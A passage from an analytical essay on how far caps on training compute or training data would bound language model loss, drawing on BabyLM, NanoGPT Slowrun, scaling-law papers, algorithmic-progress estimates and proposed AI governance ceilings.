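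The limit also had a loophole. It counted words regardless of their source, so some teams had GPT-4, which was trained on far more than 100 million words, write paraphrases or simple stories for them. Unlimited images did not help, and no entrant in the track that allowed them beat the organisers' baselines.

### Compute in the second and third rounds

The organisers noticed that the leading models had often trained for many epochs, and asked whether they had won because of their design or their compute. They fitted a regression that predicted each model's average score from the logarithm of its training compute, its basic architecture and its track, allowing for differences between teams. Compute had a clear effect, with a coefficient of 2.7 (p < 0.01), but none of the architectures did.

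If the logarithm is natural, which is the default in the software they used, ten times the compute is associated with 6.2 more points. GPT-BERT's 10.9-point lead over the baseline then corresponds to about 57 times the compute. If the logarithm is base 10, the same lead corresponds to about 11,000 times the compute.

A second regression used the teams' methods instead of compute. Building a better dataset was associated with 4.8 more points, a new training objective with 4.5 more and a new architecture with 3.5 more, while building in linguistic assumptions was associated with 7.3 fewer. Neither regression included both methods and compute, so neither separates their effects. A team that designs a better objective may also have the compute to train for longer.

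The third round limited total training compute as well as text. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that compute and score were not completely correlated, and that the best models in the 100-million-word track outperformed those of earlier years. They take this as a sign that some methods help in ways other than letting a team use more compute. That is probably right, since the best scores rose under a tighter limit. The weaker correlation is poorer evidence, because a ceiling on compute narrows the differences between entrants, which would weaken the correlation even if compute mattered as much as before.

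The third round also added a track in which models could learn from a larger teacher model, and this track produced some of the strongest entries. As with GPT-4's stories, the teacher's own training data did not count towards the limit.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) fixes the training text at 100 million tokens of web pages and ranks entries by loss alone. Compute is almost unlimited in its main track, which allows up to 64 H100 chips for seven days. Three smaller tracks allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a single machine with eight chips.

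Q Labs measured progress by data efficiency relative to a baseline method. The reported factor started at 2.4 and reached 5.5 after about a week. By 19 March 2026, Q Labs claimed a factor of 10, using an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models with 18 billion parameters in total. Like the infinite-compute experiments, the entries combined ensembles with very strong weight decay. They added distillation from each model to the next and "looping", which runs some of a model's layers several times for each token.

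Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), most of them Q Labs staff, brought the factor to about 12.9 in *q0*. They save a copy of the model at the end of every second epoch, just after the learning rate has fallen low, and then raise the rate again so that the next copy turns out different. Each copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. At the end, they use a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average.

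With 256 epochs in total, the method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. It needed only about 56 epochs to match them. It saves less than the factor of 4.6 in operations that the epoch counts suggest, and probably less than a factor of three, because it loops its layers throughout training and also runs the teacher.

### What the factor measures

The early and later factors are not directly comparable because they were measured against different baselines. Mandal and colleagues read theirs from a reference curve made with nanochat, an open-source program for training small models. On that curve, the opening entry, with a loss of 3.402, has a factor of 3.9, whereas Q Labs had announced 2.4. Measured this way, the factor rose from 3.9 to 10 over the first three weeks, an increase of about 2.6 times, compared with the fourfold rise in the announcements.

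The nanochat curve overstates gains in data efficiency. Nanochat's loss with 100 million tokens is 4.73. Mandal and colleagues' model reached 3.80 after a single ordinary pass over the same amount of text, which is already a data-efficiency gain of a factor of 2.3 on the curve. After four ordinary epochs, the model reached 3.37, a factor of 4.0. Q Labs describes the nanochat baseline as a one-epoch run, so much of the reported gain is the known benefit of repeating text.

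A fairer baseline would also repeat its text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text. If that holds here, a baseline trained for four epochs would need only about 350 million unique tokens to match the best result, and the factor of 12.9 would shrink to about 3.5. Kim and colleagues measured a similar factor, 3.75, against a baseline that was allowed to repeat its text.

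A weak baseline can inflate the factor almost without limit. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model on 40 billion unique tokens, using the same web collection and tokenizer as Slowrun, and reached a loss of 3.028. A Slowrun entry of 31 March reached 3.024 with 100 million tokens. Measured against Ganesan's model, the factor would be about 400, though the two may have used different validation text. Ganesan's run took about 100 GPU-hours on a hobby budget, and the Slowrun entry took nearly 1,500.

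In a Hacker News thread on *NanoGPT Slowrun*, one commenter worried that entrants would tune their methods to the validation text, because records are chosen by their loss on it. The organiser replied that entrants get very little information about that text from each submission, and that Q Labs would change it over time. The risk looks small so far. The validation set has 10 million tokens, and Mandal and colleagues found that repeated runs differed by about 0.001 in loss. Some records in the one-hour track beat the previous one by only 0.002 or 0.003, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but the total improvement in the main track is 0.4.

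Ranking by loss alone could also favour methods that help little on other measures, so Mandal and colleagues tested their models on three sets of science and common-sense questions. The average accuracy was 66.0 per cent, which on nanochat's curve gives a factor of 16. The gain therefore carries over to easy questions, but the factor is imprecise, since one percentage point of accuracy either way moves it between 13 and 19. Nobody has tested the Slowrun models on world knowledge with a test like the one the BabyLM entrants did badly on.

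### Separating compute from ingenuity

Comparing Slowrun's tracks roughly separates the two, because the tracks use the same text and many of the same tricks. The table lists the best entry in each track at about the same date. The factors are calculated from nanochat's curve, and the GPU-hours from the reported running times.

| Track | Date in 2026 | GPU-hours | Loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
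| 15 minutes | 24 April | 2.0 | 3.332 | 4.4 |
| One hour | 26 April | 7.9 | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Two hours | 4 May | 16 | 3.144 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 23 April | about 2,200 | 3.001 | 12.1 |

Going from 15 minutes to an hour raised the factor by about 40 per cent. Doubling the factor from there took about 280 times the compute.

Better training methods produced roughly as much improvement with little extra compute. The one-hour and unlimited tracks opened with the same entry, at 3.402. Two months later the one-hour record was 3.195, with a run 12 minutes longer on the same machine. That is about half of the improvement made in the unlimited track, where GPU-hours rose about 350-fold. The changes in the one-hour track included a different activation function, averaging the weights from different stages of training, and shuffling whole documents.

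The clearest single comparison came on the contest's second day, when Q Labs trained eight copies of the opening model and averaged them, changing little else. This took 8.6 times as much compute and raised the factor from 3.9 to 5.2.

The average exchange rate across the whole effort was about 3, though this estimate involves some guesswork. By Q Labs' figures, one pass of the baseline over 100 million tokens takes about a tenth of a GPU-hour, so a pass over 1.2 billion would take a little over one GPU-hour. The April ensemble used roughly 2,000 times that much compute to reach the same loss with a twelfth of the text. The rate is lower if the reference model was larger than the one Q Labs timed. It would be higher with a fixed recipe, because better methods account for part of the data savings.

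The NanoGPT speedrun, a sister contest, gives an idea of the labour behind such records. Text is plentiful there, and the aim is to reach a fixed loss in the least time. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and estimated that each further one per cent of speed takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500, though it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors in under two years. It warned that the list includes only ideas that worked, and that a method that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with 100 billion. Both warnings apply to Slowrun, and Q Labs itself says it is an open question how its methods behave at larger scale.

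### What developers disclose

Training records cover real models instead of contest entries, and the published figures are spread over a wide range.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 |
| Ouro, smaller | 1.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 5,500 |
| Ouro, larger | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 3,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
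| HobbyLM-500M | 500 million | 40 billion | 80 |
| SHARE-14B (planned) | 14 billion | 630 billion | 45 |
| SHARE-4B | 4 billion | 28 billion | 7 |

The models at the top are small relative to the amount of text they were trained on because small models are cheaper to run. Those at the bottom come from academic and hobby projects with little compute or little suitable text. *SHARE* (2026) describes two models for the social sciences and humanities. The smaller one made two passes over its text. The larger one was 15 per cent of the way through training at the time of the report, and will also make two passes if its training is completed.

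Compute estimates based on token counts can also be wrong. The Ouro models, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), run the same layers four times for every token, so C = 6ND understates their training compute by about a factor of four. The formula overstates compute for HobbyLM, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

None of these records gives an exchange rate between compute and text, because each covers one combination of model size and amount of text, and nobody trained the same model with less text and more compute for comparison. The rate is also hard to infer from developers' choices, because most of the text has no market price and the cost of running the finished model affects the choice as much as the cost of training it. If all text had a price and only training costs mattered, a developer minimising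 cost would buy text until another dollar spent on it lowered the loss as much as another dollar spent on compute, and the ratio of prices would give the exchange rate.

Quite different ratios of data to parameters can also require nearly the same compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that training a model on 7 tokens per parameter takes only about a tenth more compute than the optimum for the same loss. SHARE's developers describe 45 tokens per parameter as compute-optimal for their larger model, more than twice the usual figure of 20. If they are wrong, they would waste little compute.

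To place a model on the curves from the experiments, a researcher needs to know its size, how much unique text it was trained on, how many passes it made over that text, and its loss on a shared test text. Even open developers seldom publish all four. The developers of the most capable closed models generally publish neither parameter nor token counts, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are short of text, or how much compute the developers already use to make up for a shortage.

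### Growth of compute and text

The total supply of each input is easier to estimate. According to 2024 figures cited by Kim and colleagues, the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows about 3 per cent a year.

If the compute-optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, a developer's need for text roughly doubles each year while the supply hardly grows. Suppose a developer's compute-optimal training run now uses all available text once. The optimal amount will be 1.9 times the supply after one year, 3.8 times after two years, and 28 times after five.

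Four epochs over the same text would cover the first two years or so. Slowrun's factor of 12.9 would cover nearly four years, if we take it at face value and assume it holds at a vastly larger scale. The more realistic factor of 3.5 would cover about two, and these would come on top of the first two because its baseline already repeats its text. The methods also use up compute, and an ensemble that takes 50 times as much as a standard run absorbs almost three years of fourfold annual growth.

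The starting point is also uncertain. Developers who train small models on thousands of tokens per parameter will run out of fresh text sooner than the calculation assumes, but they can also switch to larger models trained on less text. The figure for web text excludes private documents and model-generated text.

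## What a cap on compute alone would bound

If a developer's compute stops growing, the optimal amount of training text stops growing too, and the existing supply may be more than enough. A compute cap limits how low the loss can go with any given training recipe, however much text is available.

### Deriving the bound

If fresh text is unlimited and compute is capped at C, the Chinchilla formula gives the lowest loss when α times the size term equals β times the data term, as in the single-pass calculation.

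The size term is proportional to N^−α and the data term to D^−β, so this condition keeps N^α proportional to D^β. Since ND is proportional to C, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The size term therefore shrinks as a power of compute, and the data term, which is a fixed multiple of it, shrinks at the same rate:

lowest reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the refitted exponents from *Chinchilla Scaling*, 0.3478 and 0.3658, the lowest reducible loss varies as compute to the power −0.178. A cap ten times tighter therefore raises that loss by a factor of 10^0.178, or about 51 per cent. Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02, which puts the rise between 48 and 53 per cent if the two errors are independent. The choice of fit matters more, since the constants that Hoffmann's team published give 42 per cent and those of Czech and colleagues give 58 per cent.

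The calculation already assumes unlimited text, so more text would not improve the result, but better text could. If each token were worth ten ordinary ones, that would exactly offset a cap ten times lower.

### Legal thresholds

Existing laws attach duties to training above a compute threshold but do not forbid it, so they do not bound the loss. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their largest developers to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

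### Proposed ceilings

Actual ceilings exist only as proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of licences, export controls and hardware restrictions that would prevent training runs above a critical size. Scher and colleagues give figures for a ceiling in their draft agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

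The proposed agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that predate the agreement could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Many of these models are already public, so nobody could stop people from using them, but large modifications would still take a lot of compute.

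Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

The table uses the refitted formula to calculate what each figure would bound if it were a strict ceiling on single-pass training.

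| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Best model size | Tokens used | Lowest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft agreement, monitoring starts | 9 billion | 180 billion | 0.32 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft agreement, ban starts | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.14 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, duties start | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.09 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York, duties start | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.06 |

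Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the best run would use about a ninth as much text as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Text would be plentiful, so developers could filter it strictly.

### How quickly better methods offset a cap

The bound applies to one recipe, and recipes improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, better methods offset a tenfold tighter cap in

ln 10 / ln g years

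At threefold yearly gains this takes about two years, and at sixfold gains about 1.3 years. Unfortunately, estimates of g vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a scaling law, with extra terms for time, to models from 2012 to 2023. It found that improvements in pre-training doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. Doubling every 8.4 months multiplies it by 2.7 a year, which other papers usually round to three.

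A newer estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Ho and colleagues measured how much the score rose with training compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the recipe stayed the same. They attributed the rest of the rise among leading models to better methods and data, and concluded that the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. The range for that yearly factor was 1 to 50, mostly because the three Llama generations responded differently to compute. The third generation gave a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues trust it less than the other two, although they found no good reason to exclude it.

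MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope implied a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Aaron Scher, who wrote the post, settled on 20-fold. Scher had also worked on the draft agreement, which a month earlier had assumed threefold gains.

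Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews these studies and gives a factor of 10 as a guess.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to offset a tenfold tighter cap |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) | 2.3 years (1.2 to 4) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
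| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |

The ranges in the last two rows are 80 per cent intervals that reflect the writers' own judgement.

The highest estimates come from the least stable method, fitting a line through a few models, which can give absurdly steep slopes. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5¹² a year. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader found it plausible that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thought this overstated real progress. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to the benchmarks,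 and many of these models reason for longer before they answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used when the model runs.

The lower estimates have problems too. Developers with the most compute often also have the best methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Correcting for this might reduce the total gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found by about a factor of ten. Over 11 years, that would lower the yearly factor only from about 2.5 to 2. Overall, the evidence seems to support a factor of several a year, but it isn't enough to tell whether that factor is three or ten.

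The capability scores also give a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a compute cap. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods and data would still have added about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a cap would remove a little under half of the yearly gain. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after the original GPT-4 and scored 1.05 points higher. At 0.3 points a year, the same progress would take three and a half years.

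### Gains that depend on growing compute

These estimates assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern components from a small language model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the components and the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7.

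Such small savings can't explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attributed much of the remaining gain to the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In their experiments, that advantage rose from a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in total. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text another 3.7, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else they counted.

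If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using more compute with two good ideas, and a cap would stop that part. Methods would then improve more slowly under a cap, so the offset times in the table would be too short.

But the paper extrapolates a long way from the LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute its conclusions are about. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving in the most recent year although training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if progress depends on growing compute. And a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still let developers benefit from any new idea that works well at that scale. They would miss only the further advantage the idea gains at larger scales.

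### Better data and better ideas

No study cleanly separates the effect of better text from the effect of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data selection gives a threefold gain or less, but they call the figure highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. If a threefold gain were included, data would account for about an eighth of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

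Epoch AI suspects that data account for most of it. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Training on a larger model's output can save especially large amounts of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

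The two positions are easier to reconcile if the source of progress has changed, since the first covers the years up to 2023 and the second mainly concerns recent models. A statistical attempt to divide the gains attributed most of them to models learning more from each token, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. A better algorithm could also help models learn more from each token.

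How much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms affects what a regulator should restrict besides compute. Scher and colleagues would limit research on training methods, which they define to include selecting and generating data. If better data is the main source of progress, restricting only algorithms would leave most of that progress unrestricted.

### Compute that a cap may not count

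A compute cap on a single training run covers only what the law defines as part of that run. Pre-training on text is now often only the first stage of training. In later reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training procedure reinforces the behavior that led to correct answers.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide compute between pre-training small models on human chess games and then training them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total compute budget grew. At 32 per cent, a cap that counted only pre-training would miss almost a third of the compute.

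A developer who had reached such a cap could put more compute into reinforcement learning, but the gains would be limited. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt by a roughly constant amount, which was smaller for models with less pre-training. For the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed the share solved within 16 attempts, and extra pre-training often helped more. If language models behave the same way, a cap on pre-training would also limit what reinforcement learning could add. Shen and colleagues found a similar dependence on pre-training in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, but nobody has run such a comparison near the proposed caps.

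SB 53's threshold and the draft agreement's ceiling both cover reinforcement learning and other later training, but not the compute a finished model uses to reason. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 96 billion parameters needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A billion such answers would take almost twice the 10²⁴ ceiling. By one estimate that Epoch AI lists, early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. On those tests, that gain would be enough to offset a cap ten times tighter.

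Scher and colleagues accept that training limits would not be enough once someone had trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe. They want to stop before that point because controlling how such a model is used would take more invasive measures.

Preparing data can also take a lot of compute, sometimes more than the training itself when a model rewrites the text. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data towards the 10²⁵ threshold. The draft agreement defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating text with an existing model would not count towards its ceiling. Inspectors would still see the text before any monitored run.

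By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Developers under the cap could train smaller models on the output of these larger ones and approach their abilities with far less compute. Epoch AI points out that this kind of copying does not take the smaller models beyond the abilities of the larger ones. MIRI's high estimate measures how quickly models trained with less compute catch up, so it may describe the first years of a cap fairly well. Progress would probably be slower once models under the cap had matched the best older ones.

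Ensembles could be another way around a per-run limit. Eight models, each trained with just under the limit, would together use almost eight times the compute allowed for one run. The large gains from ensembles described earlier came from experiments with very little text, so it is unclear how much ensembles would help a developer with plenty of text.

### The case for and against compute caps

Regulators can check a compute limit before training starts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Groups of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. Raw text cannot make up for the missing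 compute, so a developer has to find better methods or better data, or break the rules.

The main objection to a fixed cap is that it becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Combined with threefold yearly gains in methods, this cuts the cost of a given result almost fourfold a year. Methods can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of average progress.

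A regulator can respond by lowering the cap, as the international agency proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have the power to do. But to maintain the same bound, the regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in about four years at threefold yearly gains, or in two and a half years at sixfold gains. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can complete a run of that size in a week, so inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips and eventually consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers unacceptable and perhaps impossible, so they would also restrict research. Without such restrictions, a compute cap could still delay dangerous models by a few years, and by longer if much of the past progress in methods depended on growing compute.

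## What a cap on data alone would bound

A cap on data alone would still let a developer buy as many chips as it liked, so its effect depends on how far more compute can lower the loss when the amount of text is fixed. Suppose for now that the cap is 1 trillion unique tokens, about a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 8B, and that the developer makes only one pass over them.

### One trillion tokens and unlimited compute

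With the refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, the data term for 1 trillion tokens is 0.085. A compute-optimal run on that much text trains a model with 54 billion parameters and takes 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Its size term is 0.089, and the two terms add up to a reducible loss of 0.174. If data is capped at that amount, extra compute can only be used to train a larger model. This shrinks the size term towards zero, so the reducible loss can approach 0.085 but never reach it.

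By the earlier single-pass calculation, a compute-optimal run would need 7.1 times the text and 56 times the compute of the run above to reach 0.085. The factors are 8.5 and 50 with the constants that Hoffmann's team published, and 6.2 and 67 with those of Czech and colleagues.

The table shows how quickly a developer would approach the limit. The costs assume about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the rate implied by Czech and colleagues' estimate for the largest Llama 3 model.

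| Compute used on 1 trillion tokens | Cost | Parameters | Reducible loss | Compute for the same loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | $180,000 | 54 billion | 0.174 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million | 540 billion | 0.125 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.2 × 10²⁵ | $18 million | 5.4 trillion | 0.103 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.2 × 10²⁶ | $180 million | 54 trillion | 0.093 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
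| Unlimited | – | – | 0.085 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

The last column puts the two kinds of cap on one scale. By this formula, a cap of 1 trillion tokens bounds the loss about as tightly as a compute cap of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would require a data cap of about 240 billion tokens. Tightening a data cap tenfold multiplies the lowest reducible loss by 2.3, compared with 1.5 for a compute cap.

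From the third row down, the model has fewer than 0.2 tokens per parameter, where the formula has the least support.

### What the experiments change

In practice, as Kim and colleagues found, ordinary training overfits long before the model becomes infinitely large, which the Chinchilla formula cannot represent.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can. It separates the unique tokens U from the total D that the model processes:

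L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h describe a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, L₀ is about 10.8. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀.

With U fixed, a larger model reduces the first part of h and increases the third, so there is a best model size even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu fitted their formula to the repetition experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, and the fit gives a best size of about 700 million parameters for 1 billion unique tokens. Such a model would be within 0.07 of the lowest loss it could reach after 20 epochs, and within 0.02 after 100. Twenty epochs would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer who used this recipe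 would soon have little reason to buy more compute.

The formula generally predicts well. Bryant and Liu tested it on nine sets of training runs, four of their own and five published by others, by fitting it to each set without the largest runs and then predicting those runs. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. One of the two exceptions was the test most like a data cap, which was to predict the runs with the most compute in their own language experiment, where small models trained on simple stories for up to about 5,000 epochs. The older effective-data formula had less than half the error on that test.

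The formula also seems to exaggerate overfitting in larger models. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens, the fitted formula predicts a loss 2.6 per cent higher than with fresh text, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured a difference of 0.5 per cent. This may be partly because the overfitting penalty does not depend on the number of passes, so it applies even to a single pass. Bryant and Liu defend this by pointing out that large models memorise some text the first time they see it, but Lovelace and colleagues set the penalty to zero for a single pass.

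The best model size also depends on the training recipe. For 200 million tokens, Bryant and Liu's constants put it at about 220 million parameters. Kim and colleagues' standard recipe did best at 600 million, and with strong weight decay the loss was still falling at 1.4 billion. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on overfitting to stop developers, because they would only need to increase weight decay.

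Better recipes therefore recover part of the gain the single-pass formula predicts, and ensembles recover more. Both also seem to make the loss less sensitive to the cap. If the data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 that Kim and colleagues fitted hold, a cap ten times tighter raises the lowest reducible loss by 70 to 74 per cent, instead of the 132 per cent the single-pass formula gives. The experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, though, so applying their results to a trillion is a large extrapolation.

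### Why the factors do not multiply

Multiplying the published gains together may overstate their combined effect. Larger models make text worth 7.1 times as much, repetition is worth up to 16.4 passes, and Kim and colleagues report a factor of 5.17 for their best recipe. Their product would make 1 trillion tokens worth about 600 trillion.

That figure counts the same gains several times, because each factor has a different baseline. The 7.1 is for an infinitely large model, measured against a compute-optimal single pass. The 16.4 is for repeated text, measured against fresh text. The 5.17 is for ensembles of infinitely large models, measured against a standard recipe that already repeats its text and uses models far above the compute-optimal size. When Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is applied to model size and repetition together, the lowest loss matches that of a compute-optimal run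 with about 10 times the text. Multiplying the first two factors would give 116 times.

The factors may also change with the amount of text. In Qin and colleagues' formula, the ceiling on repetition depends on model size and on unique tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of text, the two effects of model size almost cancel, so the ceiling falls as U^−0.42, where U is the number of unique tokens. If the formula extrapolates to 1 trillion unique tokens and 54 billion parameters, repetition could add only about 0.65 of a pass, making the text worth at most 1.65 trillion fresh tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues' constants give 16.4 trillion for the same case.

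The lower estimate is probably too low, since the same formula underestimated the value of repeating data at 8.7 billion parameters. But the estimates of what a permitted trillion tokens is worth differ by a factor of ten, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to set the cap.

### How far a developer would go

Unlimited compute is a mathematical limit, and a developer will stop spending when a lower loss is no longer worth the price. In the single-pass table, the first $1.6 million of extra spending lowers the loss by 0.049, the next $16 million lowers it by 0.022, and the $160 million after that lowers it by 0.010. A company with many customers might well pay for the first two reductions.

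Qin and colleagues call training "compute-bound" while more passes over the data or paraphrases of it still lower the loss, and "data-bound" once they stop helping. After that point, only new text can lower the loss further for a model of a given size.

Bryant and Liu work out how a developer should divide a budget when text has a price. The budget covers both inputs:

total cost = (price per unique token × U) + (price per FLOP × 6ND)

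When a developer divides the budget in the best way, another dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it goes to a larger model, longer training or more unique text. The best division depends on how many FLOP the developer could buy for the price of one token. The table gives the paper's example for a total budget worth 10²² FLOP. The compute column follows from the other figures.

| Price of one token, in FLOP | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Training compute (FLOP) | Share spent on data | Loss |
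|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 1.0 × 10²² | 0% | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ ("web tokens") | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 12% | 2.14 |
| 10¹² ("licensed corpora") | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 63% | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ ("expert / sim") | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 86% | 2.66 |

As text gets more expensive, the developer buys less of it and repeats it more. Total compute still falls, because text takes up most of the budget and a smaller dataset suits a smaller model. A high price for data would therefore also reduce spending on chips.

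The numbers indicate only the direction of the change, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration rather than fitting them. The label prices are also unrealistically low. At 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a million tokens in the last row cost less than $6, which is less than any expert would charge to write them.

Unlike a price on data, a cap leaves text cheap up to the limit and unavailable at any price beyond it. The developer spends its whole budget on compute, divided between a larger model and more epochs.

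Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much of that budget a profit-seeking company would use. Their company has a monopoly and sells tokens written by its model. Customers pay more for a better model, and each has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them. The company pays for training and for running the model, but gets its training text free. Quality depends on whichever input is scarcer:

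quality = min(aN^α, bD^β)

If the company can train on only U tokens, the best model is just large enough for the two quantities to be equal. Any extra parameters would cost money and add nothing. The best size then grows as U^(β/α), or roughly in proportion to the text because the exponents are similar. Training takes 6NU operations, and the company pays for them at E operations per dollar, so

training spending ∝ U^(1 + β/α)/E ≈ U²/E

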